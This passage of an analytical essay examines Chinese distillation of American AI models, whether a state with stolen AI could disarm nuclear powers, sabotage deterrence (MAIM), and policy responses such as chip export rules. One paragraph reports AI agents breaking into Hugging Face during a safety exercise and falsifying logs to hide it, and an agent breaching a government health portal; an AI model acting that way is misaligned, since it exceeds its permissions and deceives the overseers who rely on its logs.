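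Some evidence of distillation comes from China. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed Chinese models' usual instructions about their identity and looked for signs of foreign origin. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, replies from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Anthropic's Claude, and replies from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. The team ranked these two and Z.AI's GLM-4-Plus among the models most likely to have been distilled. The September advisory names the developers of all three.

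A model can also learn to misidentify itself from the huge number of chatbot answers that people have posted online. In December 2023, Google's Gemini Pro sometimes identified itself as a model from the Chinese company Baidu when users asked in Chinese, but nobody concluded that Google had built it by distilling Baidu's model.

### How much did the copying gain?

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The security agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Neither gives a measurement of how much this improved the Chinese models.

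The 16 million exchanges with Claude were too few to replace a model's ordinary training data, but they may have been enough to teach it particular skills. If each exchange produced 3,000 tokens, the total was 48 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 300 times as many. But a developer needs far fewer examples to teach particular skills to a model that has already had its basic training. DeepSeek used only about 800,000 to pass on much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller ones. Anthropic attributes 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, about a fifth of that number, and 13 million to MiniMax, about sixteen times that number.

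At $15 per million tokens, 48 billion tokens would cost $720,000, a small sum for a leading AI developer. The agencies point out that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it got through distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Exchange counts are also poor predictors of quality. MiniMax allegedly made more than 80 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but few people would say it gained 80 times as much. DeepSeek may have chosen its questions better, used other American models more, or done more of the work itself.

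Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek also did independent work. It reported training an experimental version of R1 by rewarding correct answers, without worked examples to imitate. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%. When the research appeared in *Nature* in 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its web data contained some AI-generated text. The American agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models for R1. Even if they are right, the experiment suggests that DeepSeek's engineers had a useful method of their own.

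Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so the gap between published and closed models is another possible measure. Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months, and the UK AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025. In late 2024, Epoch AI used a different method and put the gap at about a year. The security agencies say the distillation campaigns began around then.

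Nobody can observe how far behind the Chinese developers would be without distillation, so the time it saved them is uncertain. The gap is now about four months, which means distillation saved about eight months if the gap would otherwise have stayed at twelve, but only two if it would have shrunk to six anyway.

During the same period, developers also published new training methods, Chinese companies gained experience, and researchers learned how to get more from the same chips. Some published models come from companies that nobody has accused. The gap between American and Chinese models also shrinks if American companies delay a release and grows if Chinese companies do.

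A sudden change in access would be a better test. If American developers blocked nearly all distillation at once, and the accused Chinese companies then fell further behind while other developers behind the frontier did not, copying had probably been important. The test would take months, because the accused companies would still have the answers they had already collected.

Distillation has also done little to give China exclusive power, because several of the accused companies publish their weights. Third countries and American companies can download the resulting models, so China gains on the United States without getting far ahead of anyone else.

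### Can a copier overtake its source?

Distillation tends to keep the copier behind the original developer, for three reasons. A model that imitates another model's answers also learns that model's mistakes. It learns mainly the kinds of tasks the copier asked about. And the copier can't start until the original is available.

Gudibande and colleagues demonstrated the second problem in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained weaker models to imitate ChatGPT, and the results impressed human judges. But careful tests showed that the imitations had closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover well. Kratsios made a similar point in his memorandum. According to the Washington Examiner, he conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of American models, and ASIS International reports his warning that they can appear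 comparable on selected tests.

A model distilled from another can come close to the original's performance on a narrow task. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 80% on a mathematics contest, and the best-known of the smaller copies DeepSeek distilled from it scored about 73%. An outsider's copy would probably do worse, because DeepSeek had full access to the original.

But a copier can sometimes do better than the original. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 30% of its attempts. If the copier asks it ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The copier can run each program and keep one that works, so its training examples will be much better than the original's typical answer. This works for code and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but much less well for military strategy.

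A copier can also combine answers from several models. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models. If two models each get 80% of problems right and make independent mistakes, a copier that can recognise correct answers can collect them for 96% of the problems. Real models often make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

A model can outperform the one whose answers it is trained on. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which had been released four years earlier, and GPT-4 did far better than that model on language tasks. The weaker model's answers brought out knowledge that GPT-4 already had. A Chinese developer with a strong model of its own might similarly use an American model to bring out abilities that its model's training had nearly produced, and then go further with methods like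 DeepSeek's.

Even so, none of the accused companies has overtaken the American developers in Epoch AI's ranking so far.

The delay may matter more than any limit on quality. A copier has to wait for the developer to release a model, then collect its answers and train its own model on them. The collecting can start quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But if the developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and copying takes another three, the copier is six months behind. The faster AI is improving, the bigger the advantage those six months give the developer.

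Distillation also requires the developer to let outsiders use the model. If a company kept its best AI research model for internal use, outsiders could not query it to make a copy, but an insider like Ding could still steal from the company, and the model's weights could still be stolen. Distillation has helped Chinese companies follow products that American companies sell, but it would be much less useful to a state trying to keep up with a secret intelligence explosion.

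## Could the thief disarm a nuclear power?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so a state that stole a superintelligence or a nanofactory would still face nuclear-armed rivals. A government that can retaliate after a first strike can refuse to submit, because an attacker that tried to conquer it would lose some of its own cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this fear of retaliation was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. To dominate the whole world, a thief would have to remove this second-strike capability from every nuclear rival or find a way to dominate them despite it, which looks like the hardest part of gaining decisive power.

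### What an attack must defeat

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast about AI and other global risks, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could stop a rival from retaliating. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could disable the command system that carries orders from leaders to the forces. Or it could build defences good enough to stop whatever the rival still managed to launch.

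| Target | What protects it | When it is most vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Thick concrete, and the ability to launch within minutes | At any time, because the attacker knows where they are |
| Mobile missiles on trucks | Movement, and cover such as netting and tunnels | In peacetime, when most are parked at their bases |
| Bombers | The ability to take off at short notice | In peacetime, when they are on known airfields |
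| Submarines | Silence, and the size of the ocean | In port |
| Command system | Spare links, and separation from other networks | In the first minutes, while leaders are still deciding |

Countries rely on different mixtures of these. Britain has only submarines. Russia and China have mobile missiles, but the United States does not, because the public would probably not accept nuclear missiles on the roads.

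In the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that a nuclear power would be easiest to disarm by a surprise attack in peacetime. The attacker would know where almost all of the defender's nuclear forces were, except for a few submarines at sea. Missiles from the attacker's submarines near the defender's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the defender's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch. If the defender was already on alert, its mobile missiles would have dispersed and more submarines would be at sea. A thief might therefore lose the chance of an easy attack if the victim discovered the theft.

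### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose the defender has 200 weapons, and the attacker destroys each one with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, about 10 weapons survive on average. The chance that none survives is

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 28,500. For an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.9965 for each weapon. For a 99% chance it needs about 0.99995, which allows one failure in 20,000 attempts.

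These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each weapon's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose the same 200 weapons are spread evenly across ten submarines, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of sinking each one. The average number of surviving weapons is still 10, but the chance that none survives rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, the defender would have at least 20 weapons left.

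A failure in the command system could disable even more weapons at once. Suppose a cyberattack has a 30% chance of cutting every command link, so that nobody can order a launch, and otherwise has no effect. The average number of usable weapons falls only from 10 to 7, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 1 in 28,500 to about 30%. An attacker would therefore look for weaknesses that all the weapons share. Governments try to remove such weaknesses. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists.

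The attack can also fail because many weapons survive for the same reason. A single early warning to the defender, or one wrong assumption in the attacker's software, may save dozens of them.

Missile defence could intercept some surviving missiles. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If ten missiles survived and the United States fired four interceptors at each, the chance of stopping all ten would be about 66%, assuming that each missile carried a single warhead and the interceptors failed independently. If each missile also released nine convincing decoys, there would be 100 targets, and the 44 interceptors could engage fewer than half of them.

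### How new technology might succeed

Replicators could in principle help a thief disarm a nuclear power in several ways at once. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud imagined sabotage devices the size of tiny insects that would enter a rival's territory and quietly disable its weapons, or swarm over them at a set time. Replicators could also produce almost any number of small interceptors, and fill the sea with so many sensors that nothing as large as a missile submarine could hide. Machines could dig deep shelters for a whole population, perhaps within days, so that a few surviving missiles would kill far fewer people. Gubrud thought a country with all this could probably disarm even the United States of 1997 with impunity.

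Aschenbrenner makes a similar claim for superintelligence in Situational Awareness. He expects better sensors to locate the quietest submarines, and millions or billions of mouse-sized drones to find and sabotage nuclear forces. He adds that robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As evidence that defence can work, he cites an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. But those missiles were conventional, so Israel could easily absorb the three or so that this rate lets through. Three nuclear missiles could have destroyed its main cities.

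Pimpale (2026) makes a more detailed argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, one that requires neither superintelligence nor robots. He argues that a disarming strike has mostly been too expensive, not physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can afford to add missiles faster than the attacker can add interceptors. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI that automates design and office work could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold or more. In his example, the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000, and the defender can no longer keep up by building more missiles. The attacker might then be able to afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and enough radar satellites to watch the whole world.

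The evidence for such a large fall in costs is thin. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28–48% of their spending, administration and sales take 21–22%, and most of the remaining 31–51% goes on production. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. For total costs to fall tenfold, production costs would also have to drop to between a fifth and a third of their current level. Pimpale argues that production costs include a lot of engineering, and that many parts are expensive only because companies make so few. A device that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand. This makes a large saving plausible, but he has not shown that costs would fall tenfold,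 let alone a hundredfold.

Greater accuracy could make an attack more acceptable to the government ordering it. Pimpale cites the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found in 2017 that modern missiles are far more precise than those of the Cold War. The explosive power needed to destroy a silo is roughly proportional to the cube of the distance by which the warhead misses. If that distance falls from 100 metres to 10, a 0.3-kiloton weapon can destroy a silo that would otherwise require 300 kilotons. Smaller explosions also produce less fallout. Pimpale estimates that a precise attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and says governments have been willing to start wars on that scale.

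The United States may once have come close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. A secret study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. The US Navy was also good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But even if each silo had a 99.9% chance of being hit, the chance of destroying all 1,398 would have been only about one in four. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union or get it to submit.

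### Can anyone find every submarine?

Submarines are the main physical obstacle to disarming a nuclear power. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy explains that seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies have to listen for submarines instead. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Shipping is making the sea noisier while submarines get quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

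AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from different instruments. A moving submarine disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and can leave a slight wake, which radar satellites might detect. Pimpale says that satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. But he accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, and that continuous tracking would require underwater drones. An hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square nautical miles. After a day, that area would grow to about 45,000 square nautical miles.

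False alarms make the search harder. Suppose software divides the ocean into a million patches and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 10,000 empty patches. It will produce about 100 false reports while searching for perhaps ten real submarines. The defender can cause more false reports by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. It can also jam the signals, destroy the sensors, or keep its submarines close to home, where its forces can protect them.

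Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years. This forecast depends on defenders having time to counter each advance. Lalwani says very fast AI progress could change the conclusion, and Winter-Levy does not rule out a temporary window in which one side can find the other's submarines. The attacker would have to find all of them in that window, because a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

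### What the defender could do

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon answers the technological case with countermeasures, many of which need no advanced AI. If an AI could hack the command system, the defender could isolate its networks more strictly and send orders using printed tables of random codes. If an AI could interfere with missiles in flight, crews could program them offline before launch. Cutting communications would protect the attacker only until the links came back, so it would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

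The defender could also stop relying on missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow.

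Building more weapons would also make a nuclear power harder to disarm. Gubrud noted that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945 and could have made several times as many. He thought China or India could build tens of thousands within about a decade, and that the United States could build hundreds of thousands with ordinary technology. Radiation would probably damage nanosystems, so nuclear weapons might be useful against an attacker's machines as well as its cities. This is one reason he thought a disarming lead was implausible, even though he could describe one.

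*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, takes the opposite view, arguing that nuclear weapons only buy time for a state to make its retaliation more secure, and that a state without comparable AI cannot do this fast enough. Pimpale's cost argument supports this view, but decoys weaken his argument. Suppose each $1 million missile carries ten decoys that cost almost nothing, and the attacker needs four $100,000 interceptors for every object it cannot identify. Stopping one missile then costs $4.4 million, even with interceptors at the lower price. The attacker's best use of AI might therefore be to recognise decoys rather than to make interceptors cheaper.

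Which side of this disagreement is right depends mostly on how much time the defender would have. It could need months or years to move weapons, isolate networks and build decoys. Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need two to five years to build its new systems after gaining a sufficient AI lead, and satellite constellations are hard to hide. A defender that noticed could probably do a good deal in that time. Replicators that multiplied within hours might leave it no time to respond.

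A frightened defender could instead launch sooner. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses weapons that shorten the time for a response, such as hypersonic missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones. It also quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who proposed in 2019 that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI. Such a system would make it harder for an attacker to win by killing leaders or cutting their communications, but a false alarm could start a war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty decided not to believe it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect nuclear powers to move closer to hair-trigger alert if AI makes their weapons easier to find.

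### A plan nobody can test

An attacker cannot rehearse the simultaneous destruction of another country's arsenal, even though it can test an interceptor or a drone. Fearon argues that AI therefore could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Thousands of machines and people would have to perform correctly on the first attempt, while the defender tried to deceive them. Simulations would help only to the extent that their assumptions were correct.

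Fearon also reports a stronger argument by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. To find hidden weapons, an attacker has to combine reports from many sensors into one picture. Geist argues that this can become impossible to compute in practice, even for a superintelligence, because the information is incomplete and the number of possible explanations grows too fast. Defenders could make it harder still with decoys. But mathematical results of this kind usually concern the hardest versions of a problem, and a careless defender might present an easy one, so the argument works best for a state that is trying to make its weapons hard to find.

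Lalwani asks how an American president would react if an AI claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A ruler with a stolen AI would have even more reason to doubt such a claim, because the AI's developers would be in a rival country. They might have altered the system before the theft, and they might be the targets of the attack it recommended.

An attacker does not need certainty, though. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), π is the probability that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* is the cost of acting. The prize has to be worth at least

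(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the required prize is 102 when the strike has an even chance of success and about 6 when it has a 95% chance. A ruler who badly wanted to dominate the world might therefore accept odds that most governments would find appalling. Even so, Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

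The same paper treats the race to AGI differently because it assumes that the loser has no credible second strike. It shows how dangerous a race would be if AGI brought complete domination, but cannot show that AGI would.

### Whom could a thief disarm?

A thief that copied an AI would be least likely to disarm the state it stole from, because the victim could use the same system to protect its submarines and watch for the thief's preparations. Pimpale's scenario requires an AI lead large enough to last the years it takes to build satellites and interceptors, and a copy would not put the thief ahead of its victim.

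Third countries would be in more danger. Pimpale treats Russia only as a possible target, because he expects it to depend on published AI models several years out of date. Britain usually has one missile submarine at sea, so a surprise attacker might need to find only that one and hit the others in port. But Britain belongs to NATO, and the attacker would also have to consider the American and French arsenals. A smaller nuclear power that no nuclear-armed ally has promised to defend, such as Pakistan, would be more exposed.

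A thief that captured the victim's only nanofactory would have the technology to itself for a while, but the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. The thief would have to disarm the victim before it retaliated or recovered. This would be very difficult if the early replicators were slow and needed special materials.

### Dominance without disarmament

Even a much larger economy might not let a state coerce a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could raise growth to tens of percent a year, so that the leader's economy would dwarf everyone else's within a decade. If two equal economies grew by 30% and 3% a year, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's already, yet the United States still cannot impose its will on Russia over matters that Moscow considers vital.

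Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's population is about 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) also rejects the claim that a larger or better nuclear arsenal lets a state force its nuclear rivals to do what it wants.

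Nuclear threats are most believable when a country's survival is at stake, and much less so in a dispute over a trade agreement, a distant island or a mine on the seabed. A much richer state could therefore win many small disputes without giving its rival enough reason to risk nuclear war. It could buy up companies, attract allies, and take unowned resources in space or the oceans. The rival might remain independent but lose most of its influence. The richer state would then have a great deal of power, but less than Bostrom's definition requires, because the rival could still refuse any demand that threatened its survival.

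Persuasion could be harder to deter, because a government may not know who is behind a propaganda campaign and could hardly start a nuclear war over one. If an AI could make most people in a country believe whatever its owner wanted, the owner would not need to destroy the country's missiles. Fearon considers this fanciful and expects more distrust and division instead. But controlling far fewer people might be enough. He admits he has no good answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons, although he adds that there might then be more urgent problems than nuclear weapons.

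A thief would find it much easier to dominate countries that have no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI might give an attacker a larger advantage. But Fearon expects AI to help defenders more once both sides have it, because attacking troops have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. Countries that felt threatened could also seek a nuclear-armed ally or try to build their own nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks AGI might make these weapons easier to acquire, so a thief that bullied its weaker neighbours could soon face more nuclear powers.

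## How would the victim and other states respond?

A state that stole an AI system would need time to turn it into power, and other governments could use that time to stop the thief, catch up or bargain. Their options would depend on how much they knew about the theft.

### Would anyone know?

The United States discovered the first Soviet atomic test from radioactive dust, but a state that copies a model and runs it in secret produces no such evidence. The victim would have to notice something odd in its records, such as several terabytes of data leaving its network, or hear about the theft from a spy in the state that stole the model. It might also recognise its model's behaviour in a product the thief released, but a thief that used the model only for hacking or weapons research would not release one.

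Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that somebody stole its model's weights this year. It then finds a pattern of network traffic that would appear in 80% of thefts and in 10% of years without one. This raises the chance of a theft to about 30%. The developer also thinks that if there was a theft, one particular rival is 60% likely to be responsible. The chance that this rival has the model is then about 18%, which few governments would consider strong enough evidence to justify bombing.

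An intrusion may not have a government behind it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. A developer that found falsified logs would now have to consider whether a stray AI agent or a foreign spy was responsible.

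A developer that only suspects a theft can still tighten its security. Its government needs to know who the thief is before it can impose sanctions, and where the thief is running the stolen system before it can sabotage that system. Third countries would usually know less than the victim. Somebody might also steal the model from the thief, so several states could end up with copies without anyone having an accurate count.

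Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised it. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under one proposal, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project to stop it from using AI to dominate others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

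Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states that want to survive would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it finished. If the rival lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it might be able to dominate everyone else. They claim that the United States and China are already in this position, because sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. The two governments would not need a treaty, only a shared understanding that neither would let the other win. The likely result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

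A state could use increasingly severe methods against a rival's project. The first two columns of the table follow the paper. The third describes how each step would affect a thief that already had a copy.

| Step | Examples | Effect on a thief with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | May reveal the theft and where the copy is |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | Slows work on a successor |
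| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | Interrupts use, but backups survive |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | Destroys compute, but not copies elsewhere |
| Wider hostilities | Strikes on many data centres, threats to other assets | May force the thief to bargain, at the risk of war |

Stealing weights counts as covert sabotage here, although it doesn't damage the original. An insider who can corrupt a model's weights can often copy them too. A state with this access would have to choose between delaying its rival and catching up with it. It might prefer to copy quietly so that it could come back for the next version.

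### What the threat requires

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the conditions a threat of sabotage must meet to deter a rival. The limits on what the rival may do must be clear, and other states must be able to see when it crosses them. The state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The threatened damage must be large enough, and the rival must weigh losses and gains roughly as expected.

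If leaders believe the prize is world domination, even a good chance of sabotage may not deter them unless it comes with some other punishment. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds, and sabotage would stop it with probability *x*. The state can expect to gain 100(1 − *x*) − 10, so it goes ahead unless *x* is above 0.9. If a state that was caught and stopped would also lose another 100, from sanctions or attacks on other targets, the threshold drops to 0.45.

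Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to keep the threat credible and limit the damage if someone carries it out:

- Governments should tell each other in advance which actions would bring which response, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.
- They should improve their tools for cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they don't need missiles.
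- Developers should build large data centres far from cities.
- Governments should agree not to fortify them. The paper compares this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences to keep each other vulnerable.
- Inspections should distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve customers. AI inspectors might eventually read a project's code on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets.

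The paper also recommends that developers keep their weights away from terrorists and small hostile states. This is hard to reconcile with leaving AI projects open to sabotage. Security would have to keep those groups out but still let in a superpower's intelligence service, which could then steal the weights as well as damage them.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that states could agree on when sabotage would be justified. For Hendrycks and colleagues, the main danger sign is AI that does AI research entirely by itself, rather than AI that helps human researchers. Developers could move from one to the other gradually, without crossing a clear line. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether the same project had gone too far. Hendrycks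 and colleagues would answer with inspections, which a state could demand by threatening sabotage if its rival refused. But the two governments would still have to define a limit before inspectors could apply it.

A state might also hide its project or put it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It would be hard to cool, and adding many more chips later would be even harder. Rivals could sabotage it during construction, recruit insiders, or threaten something else the state valued. These are good replies as long as the most advanced AI needs enormous sites, but they are weaker if developers learn to spread training across many smaller ones.

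Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if protection improved enough to stop cyberattacks and other covert methods from working, a state could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the stalemate very unstable. They still count deterrence among the promising alternatives to racing, because each side would slow the other down instead of speeding up. But they expect it only to delay advanced AI.

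Responding also risks escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, especially while many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that either country might still risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks could do enough damage and leave few signs.

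But sabotage that leaves no sign doesn't deter anyone. If a training run fails and its developers blame a software bug, they will try to fix it and start again. According to the paper, training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which helps a saboteur hide. That unpredictability could also lead a developer to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, and its government might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

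The historical evidence for MAIM is mixed. A state can covertly sabotage a strategic project, as when the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A superpower let a hostile state acquire nuclear weapons when that state had none to retaliate with. Attacking a country that already has them would take even more resolve.

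### Sabotage after a theft

Destroying one project might stop the technology before a theft, but afterwards the victim would also have to deal with the copies. If the thief kept five copies in separate places and the victim had an independent 90% chance of finding and deleting each one, the chance of deleting them all would be only 59%.

The victim might do better to attack the thief's compute. A thief that wanted to start its own intelligence explosion would probably need a huge site with its own power supply, which satellites can find. But a thief that wanted the model for hacking might need only a few hundred chips, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. Sabotage could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion, the most dangerous use of a stolen AI, but might not stop the hacking, which is the more immediate threat.

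If the stolen model was good at hacking, the thief could also use it to retaliate against the victim's data centres. But a thief that had just built a large AI site would have something valuable to lose, so MAIM might work better between two states with systems worth protecting than between a leader and a desperate follower.

Events in 2026 suggest that data centres have become targets in war. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones as an example of direct physical action to weaken an adversary's AI. A data centre is an easy target in some respects, because it cannot move and its chips stop working without power and cooling. A drone that damaged the cooling equipment might shut down chips worth far more than the drone. But destroying enough compute to stop a great power's AI project would require attacking many sites. Iran was also not attacking data centres on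 the territory of a nuclear power that regarded them as vital. The case is therefore stronger evidence that data centres are vulnerable than that the United States or China would dare to strike the other's.

A stolen nanofactory would be harder to contain, because it might have copied itself before the victim found it. An attack on it would have to come almost immediately, unless the machines needed special feedstock that the victim could cut off.

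### Tighter security

The most obvious response to a theft is better security, but it slows research. Developers may have to check every employee's background, keep computers off the internet, and stop researchers from discussing their work with colleagues on other projects. Hendrycks and colleagues include balancing security and productivity among the problems with no tidy technical solution.

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its closest rival, and new security measures slow its research by 20%. It loses a month of its lead every five months, so the lead is gone after twenty. The measures are worth this delay if they prevent a theft that would have erased the lead sooner, but the developer has to decide whether to adopt them without knowing if a theft is coming. If none was, it has given up its lead for nothing. It may also have trouble persuading investors to fund protection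 against a theft that hasn't happened.

Better security also can't recover what the thief already has, but it protects the next model. This could matter a great deal if the thief couldn't improve the stolen system by itself.

### Chips and sanctions

The victim can also try to limit the thief's compute. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued a rule on renting chips through data centres abroad. The bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

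According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. The rule also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to compete in frontier research, but enough to run about 7,600 copies of a stolen model at ten copies per chip, as in the earlier example.

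The rule applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a restricted company. It also requires licences for some exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters must also keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, according to the National Law Review.

A state would probably hesitate to load stolen weights onto rented computers in another country, where the owner or a foreign intelligence service might find them. A rule that stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad would therefore affect the use of a stolen model indirectly. The companies would need more of the chips in China for their ordinary work, leaving fewer for the stolen model.

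Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating the software built into AI chips so that a chip would lock itself if it detected that it had crossed a border without permission. This might let a victim disable smuggled chips without bombing them. The lock would not work on chips the thief made itself.

Those chips are becoming more important. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, controls still hold China back. But a threat to stop selling chips to China is much weaker if Chinese companies are already ordering few of them.

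Washington has threatened sanctions over distillation. In October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned five Chinese companies tied to Linwei Ding, whom an American court had convicted of stealing Google's trade secrets. Sanctions may discourage the next theft, but they can't undo one that has already happened. They work better when other countries join in, but several of the companies accused of distillation publish their models' weights, so other governments may be reluctant to punish a theft that gave their own companies free AI.

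### Theft in return

A victim could also spy on the thief to learn how it had changed the stolen model and what it was using the model for. The victim could then copy any improvements. If the two states kept stealing from each other, perhaps neither could hold a lead for long.

Mutual theft would favour the state with more chips, because it could get more out of every discovery that both sides had. It would also favour the state with better security. A leader that stole effectively and protected its own work could take everything the follower learned without revealing its own discoveries, which would leave it further ahead than before the first theft.

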